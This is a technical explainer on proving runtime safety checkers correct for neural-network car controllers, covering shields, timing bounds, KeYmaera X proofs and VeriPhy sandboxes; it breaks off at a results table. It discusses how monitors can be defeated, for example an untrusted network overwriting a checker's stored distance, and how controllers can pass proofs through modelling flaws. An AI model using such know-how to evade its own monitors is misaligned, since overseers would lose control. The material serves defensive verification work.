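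Speeding up is an uncomfortable fallback on a real road, where there may well be a third car in front. The proof doesn't address this conflict because it covers only one other car. In Loos and colleagues' approach, each car checks only the car directly ahead and keeps enough room to stop, whatever that car does. They prove that a line of any number of cars stays free of collisions if all the cars start a safe distance apart and follow this rule. Like RSS, this approach makes the car behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. That seems better for ordinary traffic, but it can't protect a car from a driver who ignores the rule.

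### What happens after a rejection?

The simplest design replaces a rejected command with the fallback. In the model of Prebet and colleagues, the fallback for a car following another is to brake at some rate between b and B. The design works with any controller because the checker needs only one proposed action, which is all that conventional driving software usually produces.

A neural network often outputs more than its chosen action. The highway-driving network that Prebet and colleagues tested scores three actions, braking, idling (called coasting here) and accelerating, and normally carries out the one with the highest score. If the checker rejects that action, the scores still show which of the other two ranks higher. A *shield*, as the term is used here, limits the controller to the permitted actions and lets it use the scores to choose among them.

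Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), call their version *justified speculative control*. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. In each cycle, the program first compares the car's latest movement with the movement that the verified model predicted. If they match, it tests every available action and lets the learner choose from those that pass. Otherwise, the learner may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the model has just proved inaccurate, so tests based on it no longer justify restricting the learner, which may find a way back to familiar conditions.

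That last rule seems a poor default for a car on a public road, since braking is usually a better response to surprise than experimenting. Prebet and colleagues relaxed it because their simulator departed from the model so often that the full comparison would have switched the shield off most of the time. Instead, they checked only whether the car was still in a state that satisfied the invariant.

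The two designs can produce quite different driving. Suppose a network always scores accelerating at 2 m/s² highest, coasting next and braking at 5 m/s² lowest. The vehicle it controls starts 52 m behind a car that holds 20 m/s. The table shows the speed, gap and resulting action at the start of each half-second cycle.

| Time | With replacement | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s, 52.0 m: brake | 25 m/s, 52.0 m: coast |
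| 0.5 s | 22.5 m/s, 50.1 m: accelerate | 25 m/s, 49.5 m: brake |
| 1 s | 23.5 m/s, 48.6 m: accelerate | 22.5 m/s, 47.6 m: accelerate |
| 1.5 s | 24.5 m/s, 46.6 m: brake | 23.5 m/s, 46.1 m: coast |
| 2 s | 22 m/s, 45.0 m: accelerate | 23.5 m/s, 44.4 m: coast |
| 2.5 s | 23 m/s, 43.8 m: brake | 23.5 m/s, 42.6 m: coast |

With replacement, the car brakes hard three times in three seconds and never coasts, because coasting is neither the network's first choice nor the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warned about this chatter. With a shield, the same network brakes once. Both cars are equally safe under the model. Prebet and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their simulations, where neither design crashed. The shielded network idled in 6.3% of time steps, while the network with replacement never idled.

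*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-shielding, which overwrites an unsafe action, from pre-shielding, which gives the learner a list of safe actions. Pre-shielding needs a controller that can choose among alternatives. Several popular learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding easy to add. Adding it to other algorithms can be difficult, while overwriting is generally simple. Overwriting can also provide some of the advantage of pre-shielding by choosing an action close to the rejected one, or the second-best action if the algorithm supplies a ranking.

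When the controller proposes an exact acceleration rather than one of three actions, the checker can easily find the closest permitted acceleration and use it instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this *action projection* and lists it beside replacement and the masking of unsafe actions. At 52 m, projection would cut a proposal of 2 m/s² to about 0.75 m/s², a change passengers would hardly feel. However, projection can make it harder for the controller to learn during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes how different unsafe actions are mapped to the same safe one and earn the same reward. A learner gets the same result whether it proposes 1 m/s² or 2 m/s², so it can't tell which was closer to safe.

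A smoother response to rejection still doesn't ensure that the controller drives well. Fulton and Platzer trained a simple cruise controller with their method and ran it from 12,848 starting situations. After 100,000 training steps it avoided every crash, but from 12,375 of those situations it braked too often and lost the car ahead.

Every shield also needs at least one action it can permit. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this property *realizability*, and Fulton and Platzer's algorithm assumes it. In the car-following check, braking at b is always permitted as long as the car is safely behind, which it may not be if another driver cuts in. If a car doing 20 m/s suddenly appears 30 m ahead, the car in the running example needs a gap of 37.5 m even if it brakes, so no action passes. The replacement design brakes anyway, because its rule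 applies the fallback without testing it. A shield needs a separate rule for when no action passes, and braking as hard as possible is the obvious choice.

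## Why must the check cover every moment until the next decision?

The test in the previous section assumes that an accepted action lasts for a full control cycle. In a real car, the next decision may come sooner, and the car ahead can brake or speed up at any point before then. The checker has only an upper limit, T, on the wait, so it must reject an action if any wait up to T could leave the car unable to stop in time.

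### Why the wait varies

A control program runs at intervals, and the car keeps moving between runs. Platzer (2013), in *Events & Delays*, compares a controller that ignores those gaps to a driver who opens their eyes once a second.

The gaps between decisions vary because driving software consists of many small programs that compete for the same computer. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which a timer starts the control step every 30 milliseconds and object detection every 100. How long each step takes depends on the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports experiments in which changes in the processor's clock speed alone delayed the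 timed steps.

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the delay from sensor data to driving decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. The delay averaged 522 milliseconds and ranged from 320 to 1,418. Passing data between programs took about 70% of the average. This delay is the age of the data behind a decision, not the time between decisions. A car could issue a command every tenth of a second and still base each one on data half a second old, so a safety argument needs a limit on both.

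### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

Checking only where the car will be after T seconds, the longest possible wait, can miss a collision that happens sooner. Suppose a car moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² (a = −4), and T is 1 s. The formula for the distance covered, vt + ½at², gives 0.5 m after half a second but 2 − 2 = 0 m after one second. If an obstacle stands 0.3 m ahead, the check at one second would pass, although the car would hit the obstacle after 0.18 s at about 1.3 m/s.

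Adding the braking distance from the final speed doesn't fix the check, as the previous section showed with a car creeping towards a queue. Here, with b = 5 m/s², the total is 0.4 m but the car needs 0.5 m, so the check would still miss an obstacle 0.45 m away.

Platzer illustrates the same mistake with a paddle that must keep a ping-pong ball below a height of 5. The controller predicts the ball's height one time unit ahead and leaves the ball alone if it will be low enough then. With gravity set to 1, a ball rising at speed 0.5 from height 4.9 will be back at 4.9 after one time unit, but it goes above 5 on the way. Platzer's first repair also tests whether the ball could ever reach 5. This is safe, but it makes the paddle hit balls that are still near the ground. The better repair applies the extra test only to balls slow enough to start falling before the next decision. The three-case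 condition for cars likewise has a separate rule for a car that will stop within the cycle.

A computer-checked proof can miss this error if the model has the wrong timing. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) studied a checker that must stop a car before a fixed point. The general formula wrongly accepted some braking commands, so they added a case for a car that stops early. They then showed that the faulty formula becomes provable if the model makes every wait between decisions last exactly T. Because the car in their model can't reverse, the model then discards the dangerous runs, in which the car brakes to a halt before T.

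### Keeping a stopped car stopped

The return journey in the first example is the imaginary reversal described in the previous section, which a model of braking has to rule out explicitly.

Selvaraj and colleagues end each stretch of motion before the speed becomes negative. That limit isn't enough with two cars, because one set of equations moves both cars and the clock. If the car ahead stopped while its acceleration was still negative, the clock and the following car would stop too, even if the follower was about to hit it. Prebet and colleagues add a correction that sets a stopped car's acceleration to zero, so that time and the other car can continue. The correction is part of the physics, so it can take effect before either car's next decision.

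The limit is still an assumption about the world. Selvaraj and colleagues note that the guarantee fails where a car might travel backwards, such as on a steep, slippery road. They suggest excluding such roads from the conditions the system is designed for.

Other limits can make a proof worthless. One of Platzer's early attempts restricted the ball to heights of 5 or less. The proof succeeded only because the model excluded greater heights, which a real ball could still reach. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* that if a car model's assumptions leave braking as the only possibility, a safety proof shows nothing about the controller. Forbidding reverse motion is reasonable on a level road because the brakes prevent it.

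### Why the longest wait is the worst case

Checking every moment separately would be impossible, since there are infinitely many. Fortunately, one calculation covers them all. Suppose the car carries out the proposed action for t seconds and then brakes at b until it stops. The total distance is

D(t) = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b)

The test in the previous section uses D(T). It covers shorter waits too if D(t) never decreases as t grows. To find out, differentiate D with respect to t. The first two terms give v + at, and the last gives (v + at)a/b, so the rate of change is

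(v + at)(1 + a/b)

The first factor is the car's speed at time t, which isn't negative while the car moves forwards. The second isn't negative as long as a is at least −b. The distance therefore never shrinks as t increases, so t = T is the worst case.

The table shows this for the running example, where v = 25 m/s, u = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Each entry is D(t) minus the 25 m that the car ahead needs to stop.

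| Proposed action | Brake at once | After 0.1 s | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, a = 2 | 37.5 m | 41.0 m | 46.3 m | 55.35 m |
| Coast, a = 0 | 37.5 m | 40.0 m | 43.75 m | 50.0 m |
| Brake gently, a = −2 | 37.5 m | 39.0 m | 41.2 m | 44.85 m |
| Brake at b, a = −5 | 37.5 m | 37.5 m | 37.5 m | 37.5 m |
| Brake hard, a = −8 | 37.5 m | 36.0 m | 33.9 m | 30.6 m |

In the last row, D(t) decreases with t because a is below −b, which makes the derivative's second factor negative. The worst case is then t = 0, when the next decision comes immediately and only the guaranteed braking remains. For a car that stops partway through the cycle, D(t) rises until the stop and then stays constant, so the worst case is the stopping point.

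It also deals with the car ahead, which may change its acceleration at any moment. If that car has speed u and acceleration c, the point where it would stop if it braked at B from now on moves forward at a rate of u(1 + c/B). Since no car brakes harder than B, this point never moves backward, even if the driver brakes, releases the pedal and brakes again within half a second.

An accepted action therefore keeps the follower's stopping point behind that of the car ahead throughout the wait. This also rules out a collision during that time. If the bumpers touched, the follower would have to be travelling at least as fast as the car ahead at that moment. Because b is no greater than B, the follower would then need at least as much road to stop, so its stopping point would no longer be behind.

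### A clock with an upper limit

Proving this for a whole trip requires a model that allows for waits of unknown length. Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) does this with a water tank whose controller adjusts the flow. Each time the controller runs, it resets a stopwatch. The water then flows for any length of time from zero up to the stopwatch's limit. The intervals can differ in length, and a proof about this model must hold for all of them.

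With two cars, the other car can change its acceleration many times while the controlled car continues under one old command. Prebet and colleagues model this by using a running clock and recording when the controlled car last made a decision. In each round of their model, the other car may choose any acceleration within its limits, while the controlled car may skip its turn if less than T has passed since its last decision.

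This affects the invariant, which has to hold in the middle of a cycle as well as at its start. Prebet and colleagues replace T with the time remaining, r, which is T minus the time elapsed since the last decision. For a car that is accelerating, coasting or braking gently without coming to a stop, the condition becomes

d > vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

In the running example, the follower starts coasting 52 m behind the car ahead, with T = 0.5 s, and the car ahead immediately brakes at 8 m/s². After 0.2 s, the gap is 50.84 m and the car ahead has slowed to 18.4 m/s. With 0.3 s remaining, the follower needs 48.84 m, so it still has 2 m to spare, the same as at the start. If the invariant used the full half second again, it would require 53.84 m and fail, although the car is safe. When the time remaining reaches zero, the formula requires only the room the fallback needs to brake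 at once.

### When a decision comes late

The proof covers only waits of up to T. If a decision comes later, the guarantee no longer applies, though the car will not necessarily crash. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019) distinguishes the longest the controller can take to act again from the longest the physical system can safely go without it. At 52 m, the controller is due within 0.5 s, but the car can coast safely for 0.58 s, so a delay of up to 80 milliseconds would use up at most the spare 2 m.

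Suppose instead that the decision comes after 0.8 s. If the car ahead has been braking fully from the start, the follower hits it at about 7.4 m/s (27 km/h). If the car ahead has held its speed, the gap is still 48 m and the delay has no visible effect. Most delays on real roads would be harmless like this, so a good driving record is weak evidence that the software meets its deadlines.

The guarantee can hold even when the neural network is slow, because the checker can apply the fallback if no proposal arrives by the deadline, just as it would after a rejection. The limit T then has to hold for the checker and its connection to the brakes, which are much simpler than the network. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) develops a related idea by turning a proof about safe positions into a time limit within which the system must hand over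 safely or start a fallback.

Someone still has to establish T. Yano and Azumi consider absolute timing guarantees impractical on the processors that driving software needs. A calculated worst-case time tends to be far too long, while the longest time measured in tests may be too short, even with a margin added. An alternative is to estimate the probability that a step exceeds a given time. Even a small probability matters, because a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a deadline missed once in a million cycles would be missed about every 28 hours of driving.

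For these rare misses, Autoware has an emergency stop, with copies of the software it needs on both the main computer and a second one. Yano and Azumi argue that the stop must have the highest priority and should begin before the deadline passes. When to trigger the warning is still an open problem, because a warning that comes too late leaves no time to react and one that comes too early causes needless stops. A monitor can still brake after the deadline, but Mitsch and Platzer call this best-effort mitigation when nothing limits how far reality may depart from the model.

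Designers can also allow for a few missed deadlines. *REPOSE* (2026) uses "weakly hard" timing, which limits how many deadlines a task may miss within a given period. If a checker is due to run every 0.1 s and may miss one check but never two in a row, the longest time between checks is 0.2 s. Setting T to 0.2 s restores the guarantee but requires the vehicle to keep a longer gap.

### What a longer wait costs

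A coasting car in the running example needs a gap of 37.5 + 25T metres, so each extra tenth of a second between decisions adds 2.5 m. The table also covers acceleration and gentle braking.

| T | Brake gently, a = −2 | Coast, a = 0 | Accelerate, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 39.0 m | 40.0 m | 41.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 44.85 m | 50.0 m | 55.35 m |
| 1 s | 51.9 m | 62.5 m | 73.9 m |
| 1.5 s | 58.65 m | 75.0 m | 93.15 m |

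At 52 m, a checker with T = 0.1 s accepts all three actions, but with T = 1 s it rejects coasting and only just accepts braking at 2 m/s². The longer T restricts the car at every decision, even if nearly every wait is much shorter than T.

Making the software faster on average therefore helps the checker only if the longest wait also gets shorter. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) changed the order in which a simulated version of Autoware runs its tasks. Compared with the default order, this cut the longest delay from the laser sensors to the collision estimate by 63%, or roughly 40 milliseconds, to under 25 milliseconds. If a designer could guarantee the same reduction in T, the coasting car could follow about 1 m closer.

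## How is the check proved correct and turned into running code?

Careful engineers working by hand made mistakes in both the RSS formula and its first repair. The three-case condition for a proposed acceleration is longer than either, so Prebet and colleagues had a computer check every step of its proof. Other researchers have built tools that extend such a proof to the program that runs on the vehicle.

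### A car as a logical formula

The proofs use *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, a logic for systems that mix program steps with continuous motion. For example, the unrealistic car from the first section is a distance p from a wall, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. In dL, one control cycle is a short program with four parts.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
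| v := ∗ | Pick any velocity at all |
| ?(p + Tv > 0) | Keep only picks that leave the car short of the wall after T seconds |
| t := 0 | Reset a stopwatch |
| {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} | Let the car move at velocity v for any length of time up to T |

The last part is a pair of differential equations. They state that the position changes at the rate v and that the stopwatch advances one second per second. A star after the whole program means that the cycle repeats any number of times. The safety claim is then a single formula:

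T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})∗] p > 0

In words, if T is positive and the car starts short of the wall, it is still short of the wall after every possible run of the program. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The motion may end at any time up to T, so the guarantee covers every moment along the way. The logic also has angle brackets, ⟨ ⟩, which mean "after at least one possible run".

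The formula allows any velocity that passes the test, so a single proof covers a cautious controller, an aggressive one and a neural network, provided that something enforces the test. The proof excludes any run that fails the test. This is convenient for describing permitted actions, but a test in the wrong place can exclude dangerous runs that the proof should cover.

### Why one proof covers a trip of any length

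Nobody can examine infinitely many cycles one by one. The proof instead relies on an invariant, and Mitsch and Platzer set out the three facts that it has to establish:

- The invariant is true at the start.
- If it is true before a cycle, it is true after the cycle.
- Whenever it is true, the system is safe.

For the small car, the invariant is p > 0. It is true at the start by assumption, and it is the same as the safety condition, so only the middle fact remains to be proved. After t seconds the car is at p + vt. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, the car is closest to the wall at the end of the full T seconds, and the test has already ensured that p + Tv is positive.

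The invariant is therefore true at the start and end of the first cycle, so it is also true at the start of the second, and so on for any number of cycles. Prebet and colleagues consider this a major advantage over many methods that compute where a car could be by simulating sets of positions forwards, because those methods often cover only a limited time.

For a car that needs time to brake, the invariant must be stronger than the safety condition, because a fast car a metre behind a slower one may not have hit it yet but can no longer avoid a crash. The invariant must also include the condition that the follower is safely behind, meaning that it could still stop in time by braking at b. The second fact then becomes the hard one to prove, and the proof is essentially the argument of the last two sections.

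Finding a suitable invariant is usually the creative part of such a proof, and once a person supplies one, the rest is often automatic.

### The computer-checked proof

Prebet and colleagues carried out their proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. The program uses fixed rules to split a claim into smaller ones until only statements about real numbers remain, and an algebra solver checks whether those are true. The model includes the checker and the fallback. At each decision, the controller may pick any acceleration the car can physically produce, and if the pick fails the three-case condition, the fallback replaces it. The proof excludes only starting positions from which the fallback couldn't prevent a crash, since no controller could be safe there.

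Cars in a single lane can't change order, so the team proved the case of a car ahead separately from the case of a car behind. Each proof includes a lemma, or preliminary result, showing that the condition continues to hold over a period of motion.

| Result | Proof steps | Time | Time spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma, controlled car behind | 15,378 | 21.4 s | 10.6 s |
| No collision, controlled car behind | 21,068 | 14.7 s | 8.2 s |
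| Lemma, controlled car ahead | 17,456 | 14.5 s | 9.9 s |
| No collision, controlled car ahead | 25,689 | 16.4 s | 6.9 s |

A person would struggle to check 21,068 steps without making a mistake. The step counts for the main results include their lemmas, but the times evidently don't, so checking the whole case of following another car took about 36 seconds in total. That is only computer time, and it leaves out the weeks or months that people may spend finding the model and the invariant.

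The proof treats b, B, T and the other limits as symbols, so it holds for every combination of values that meets the stated conditions. A manufacturer that fits weaker brakes or a slower computer has to change the numbers in the check but doesn't need a new proof.

The team also reused the safety result when they replaced the general controller with one that chooses among braking, idling and accelerating. They proved that the new model *refines* the old one, meaning that the old model can also reach every state the new one can. So if the old model can never reach a collision, neither can the new one. The refinement proof took 2.9 seconds, and extending the safety result to the three-action controller took another 1.2 seconds.

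### The same treatment for RSS

Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS distance is safe for two cars travelling in the same direction. Their model lets both cars drive freely when they are at least that distance apart, and otherwise requires the follower to decelerate at b or more.

They also used the angle brackets to prove that the distance is the shortest possible. If the gap is any shorter than the formula requires, the worst-case run of the model, which defines the formula, ends in a collision. A designer who wants a shorter safe gap therefore has to change one of the model's assumptions.

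A second pair of proofs covers two cars driving towards each other, as on a narrow road. Both must brake, and neither gains room from the other's stopping distance, so the formula adds the two distances instead of subtracting one. If the cars in the running example approached each other at 25 and 20 m/s, with the same response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of 2 m/s², they would need 80.35 m and 54.35 m to stop, so the safe distance would be 134.7 m, compared with 55.35 m when one follows the other.

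Proving sideways safety remains an open problem. A car has to stop before it can reverse, so the proofs can treat each direction of travel separately, but a car drifting left can start drifting right without pausing.

The same-direction formula in the printed paper mistakenly gives the extra distance from accelerating as ½A instead of ½Aρ². For a response time of 2 s and A = 2 m/s², this makes the gap 3 m too short. The theorem would be false with this formula, so the mistake is presumably in the typesetting and not in the proof. It is still a good reason to generate the running check from the proved model instead of copying the formula from the paper.

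### When a proof succeeds for the wrong reason

A theorem prover checks the reasoning, but people write the model and can make mistakes in it. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a faulty checker that KeYmaera X proved safe in two different models. The car has to stop before an obstacle. The checker accepts a proposal if the car, accelerating as hard as it can, would still be short of the obstacle at the end of the cycle, but it doesn't ensure that the car would then have room to brake.

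The first model lets the obstacle's position change at the start of each cycle, as long as the car still has room to brake. This restriction leads to an absurd result, although it seems fair, since no checker could prevent a collision with an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car.

Suppose the car is stationary, 1 m from the obstacle. The cycle lasts 1 s, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the car brakes at 3 m/s². At full acceleration the car would cover exactly 1 m, so the checker accepts a proposal of 1.8 m/s². One second later the car has covered 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m, so on a real road it would hit the obstacle.

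In the model, however, a new cycle begins and the restriction applies again. The obstacle would now be too close if it stayed still, so the logic discards every run in which it stays still. In the remaining runs, the obstacle has jumped to at least 1.44 m from where the car started. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an *exploiting controller* because it is safe only when its bad decisions force the obstacle out of the way.

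The proposed remedy is an additional proof that the model allows the obstacle to stay put whenever the invariant is true. In the example, the original proof used the weak invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle, and the additional proof fails for it. The additional proof succeeds for a stronger invariant, that the car can still stop before the obstacle. But the faulty checker doesn't preserve this invariant, so KeYmaera X can no longer prove the checker safe. A simpler precaution is to give the obstacle an explicit option to do nothing in every cycle. That works here, though the right default may be harder to identify in a complicated model.

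The flaw in the second model is its assumption that the untrusted controller never proposes an acceleration that would carry the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. Since the obstacle is always at least a braking distance away, the car can't reach it, and the proof succeeds even without the checker. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an *unchallenged controller*. The assumption also prevents the car from ever moving, because the car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

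To rule this out, they require a proof that at least one run would break the invariant without the checker. The error is particularly serious for an untrusted controller, because any such assumption brings back the need to trust the controller, which the checker was supposed to remove.

They then corrected the checker by adding the braking distance for the car's speed at the end of the cycle. The corrected model passed both additional tests, as did an older published model of the European Train Control System. Monitoring the assumptions while the car drives would not have made the faulty version safe, because by the time a monitor detected that the obstacle was too close, the car would already have accelerated towards it.

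The highway model of Prebet and colleagues appears to avoid both errors. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits, however close the controlled car is, so the model never forces it out of the way. The controlled car's controller may propose anything from full braking to full acceleration, and many of those proposals would cause a crash if the checker allowed them.

The work on modelling errors also offers some help with finding invariants. For a car approaching an obstacle, the strong invariant describes exactly the states from which the car can still stop. Control engineers call this set of states the *maximal control invariant set* and have published formulas for it for several kinds of motion. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest that a prover could take its invariants from these formulas instead of relying on a person to devise them.

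### Deriving the check from the model

The proved model contains loops, differential equations and instructions such as "pick any velocity", none of which a small computer in a car can evaluate in a few milliseconds. For the run-time check, engineers need a formula that takes a few numbers and returns yes or no.

Monitoring the safety condition directly would be too late, as described in the first section. Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the invariant directly would also be too late, because the proof guarantees the fallback only while the invariant holds.

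The ModelPlex method takes the values before the controller acts and the values the controller proposes, and checks whether at least one run of the verified model leads from the old values to the new ones. If so, the model's safety proof covers that step, whatever software produced it.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a small robot that drives along a corridor and must not hit obstacles. The robot's distance from the nearest obstacle is d and its top speed is V. In the verified model, the controller may always stop, and it must stop if d is less than TV, the distance the robot covers at top speed in a full cycle of length T. Otherwise it may choose any velocity v from 0 to V. After either choice, it resets the stopwatch t.

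Let a small plus sign mark the proposed values. In dL, the claim that the model allows the step is

⟨control⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

where "control" stands for the program just described. ModelPlex turns this into ordinary arithmetic one piece at a time. The choice between driving and stopping becomes an "or". The test on the distance becomes a condition on the old values. "Pick any velocity" means that some suitable velocity exists, and since it has to equal v⁺, ModelPlex simply puts v⁺ in its place. What remains is

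((d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and d⁺ = d and t⁺ = 0

together with the condition that T and V aren't negative. The part d⁺ = d stops a controller from passing the check by altering the distance measurement.

With the robot's values, V = 25 cm/s and T = 0.22 s, TV is 5.5 cm. The check accepts any velocity up to 25 cm/s at 50 cm from an obstacle, but only a stop at 5 cm. At 5 cm it would reject even 10 cm/s, although the robot would cover just 2.2 cm before the next decision. This is because the check is derived from a verified model that compares the distance to the obstacle with TV, the distance covered at top speed, and not with the distance covered at the proposed speed.

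KeYmaera X does all of this in advance, including the slow algebra, and proves each reduction correct. The vehicle only has to put numbers into the finished formula. The reductions only have to guarantee that every step that passes the check is one the model allows, so the check may reject some allowed steps. The automation also prevents mistakes that people easily make when they derive a check from a model by hand, such as testing a limit at the end of a stretch of motion but not at the beginning.

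For the highway car, Prebet and colleagues derived the check from the three-action model and then simplified it. If the car is behind another and the invariant is true, braking needs no further test. Idling and accelerating need only the three-case condition. Proving the two versions of the check equivalent took 104.6 seconds, longer than the four collision and lemma proofs combined.

### From formula to machine code

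Programmers can still make mistakes when they turn the formula into code. For example, Prebet and colleagues write braking as a negative number. Suppose a programmer entered the guaranteed braking as 5 instead of −5 in the term for the extra distance covered before the next decision. In the running example, the program would then calculate that accelerating at 2 m/s² needs a gap of 45.15 m instead of 55.35 m, so with a gap of 52 m it would accept a proposal that it should reject.

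VeriPhy removes this step. It is a chain of tools that turns a verified dL model and an untrusted controller into a program for the vehicle's processor. Bohrer and colleagues call this program a *sandbox*. It first checks that its initial sensor readings satisfy the model's starting conditions, then repeats the following cycle.

1. Get a proposal from the untrusted controller.
2. Evaluate the check. If the proposal passes, keep it. If not, replace it with the fallback.
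3. Send the resulting command to the motors.
4. Read the sensors and test whether the robot moved as the model allows.

The last step tests the physical world, and if the test fails, the sandbox raises an alarm because the proof no longer applies. The sandbox is a dL program, so KeYmaera X can prove that it is safe. This proof also requires the fallback to pass the check whenever the invariant is true. Otherwise, the sandbox could reject an unsafe action and replace it with another unsafe one.

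The proof is about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but a processor stores only a fixed number of digits. The resulting rounding could make a check give the wrong answer when it compares two nearly equal distances. VeriPhy therefore stores each quantity as an interval, with the true value certain to lie between its lower and upper limits. It adds two intervals by adding the lower limits and the upper limits separately. If a result is too large for the 32 bits available, it uses infinity as the limit.

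A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. In the running example, coasting needs a gap of 50 m. Suppose very coarse rounding left this figure between 49.9 and 50.1 m. The check is certainly true for a gap of 52 m and certainly false for a gap of 49 m. For a gap of 50 m the answer is "unknown", which the sandbox treats as a failure, so it uses the fallback. Rounding can therefore make the sandbox reject a few safe actions near the limit, but it can't let an unsafe one through.

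Even this drawback was negligible on the robot. The team measured time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second, so multiplying the two gives a whole number of micrometres and needs no rounding. The longest distance in the experiment, 75 cm, is 750,000 micrometres, which fits in 20 bits.

The final step is compilation, which translates a program into instructions for a particular processor. Compilers can contain bugs, so the team used CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions do what the source program specifies. They wrote the sandbox in CakeML and proved that it matches the dL version. The safety result therefore applies to the program the processor runs, provided the robot behaves as the model assumes.

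In modest tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s. One controller stopped in time by itself, so the sandbox did not intervene. Another sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The sandbox switched to the fallback about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of slow communication with the distance sensor rather than the check.

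A robot this slow can stop almost at once, and the team included its stopping distance of about 2.5 cm in the measured distance. A car needs the longer condition, which has squares and fractions. The tools can handle motion like a car's in principle, since VeriPhy also produced sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration.

### What still has to be trusted

No single prover could cover the whole chain, so KeYmaera X handles the physics, Isabelle/HOL the interval arithmetic, and HOL4 the code. A definition could change meaning at each connection between them. Bohrer and colleagues reduced the risk by having a separate verified program recheck the KeYmaera X proofs, so an invalid proof would go undetected only if both accepted it. The recheck took 6.5 seconds for the robot.

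The team acknowledges that users still have to trust the cores of the two general-purpose provers, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and the hand-made translation of definitions from one prover to the other. Users also have to trust a short program that reads the proofs in, and the solver that settles statements about real numbers. Solvers that produce a checkable proof exist, but the team found that they didn't scale well enough to use.

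These risks seem small compared with those that arise where the program relies on drivers and hardware. The sandbox gets its distances from a sensor driver and sends its commands through a motor driver, and the proof assumes that both work correctly. It also treats each sensor reading as exact. The interval method could represent a reading as "between 49 and 51 cm", but this version didn't. The program may also run out of memory and stop.

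The proof also assumes that each cycle finishes within T. VeriPhy checks this at run time by measuring the delay and raising an alarm if the cycle took too long. To make delays more predictable, the sandbox clears unused memory at the end of every cycle instead of at irregular intervals.

Memory isolation matters most for an untrusted controller. The neural network and the checker may run on the same computer, and the proof assumes that the network can't write to the checker's memory. If it could, a bug or an attacker might change the stored distance from 5 cm to 50 cm. The check would then accept full speed, even though the verified code worked as specified. VeriPhy assumes this isolation but doesn't provide it. One way to provide it is to run the network and the safety monitor in separate compartments of the computer, as the rover described in the first section does.

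The published checks for cars have not yet gone through every step from proof to verified running code. Prebet and colleagues tested theirs in Python, which lacks VeriPhy's compilation guarantees. Strauss and Mitsch proved that their translation from dL to Python preserves safety, but they treated Python's rounded numbers as exact and suggested interval arithmetic as a later improvement. Ignoring the rounding is reasonable in a simulation, because ordinary Python numbers are accurate to far less than a micrometre at these distances. A production car would need stronger guarantees, because Python's interpreter is a large unverified program and does not guarantee an answer within the control cycle.

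## What happened when the check was placed around neural-network drivers?

In 2025 Prebet and colleagues put their proved check around a neural network driving on a simulated highway. When the car ahead braked hard, the network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the check, it never crashed. They also tried to prove that the network was safe without the check, then retrained a smaller network and tried again. Both proof attempts failed, although the second network had not crashed in testing.

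### The highway test

The task came from a shared challenge problem for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The problem included a written specification, an open-source simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. Prebet and colleagues trained their own network because the supplied ones didn't use the actions the specification described.

The network had two layers of 256 neurons. It received the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, and chose between braking, idling and accelerating.

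The team tested the check in two kinds of traffic. In the default traffic, the car ahead followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula devised to study congestion. In the braking traffic, the car ahead made an emergency stop, and the controlled car's brakes delivered only the guaranteed rate b.

The simulator generated random starting situations, and the team kept only those that satisfied the invariant, meaning the car could still avoid a crash by braking at b. Too few qualified at the normal traffic density, so the team reduced the traffic. They then ran 1,000 simulations for the network alone, for the network with unsafe actions replaced by braking, and for the network with a shield. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a crash and the mean and standard deviation of the reward.

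| Design | Crashes, default traffic | Reward, default traffic | Crashes, braking traffic | Reward, braking traffic |
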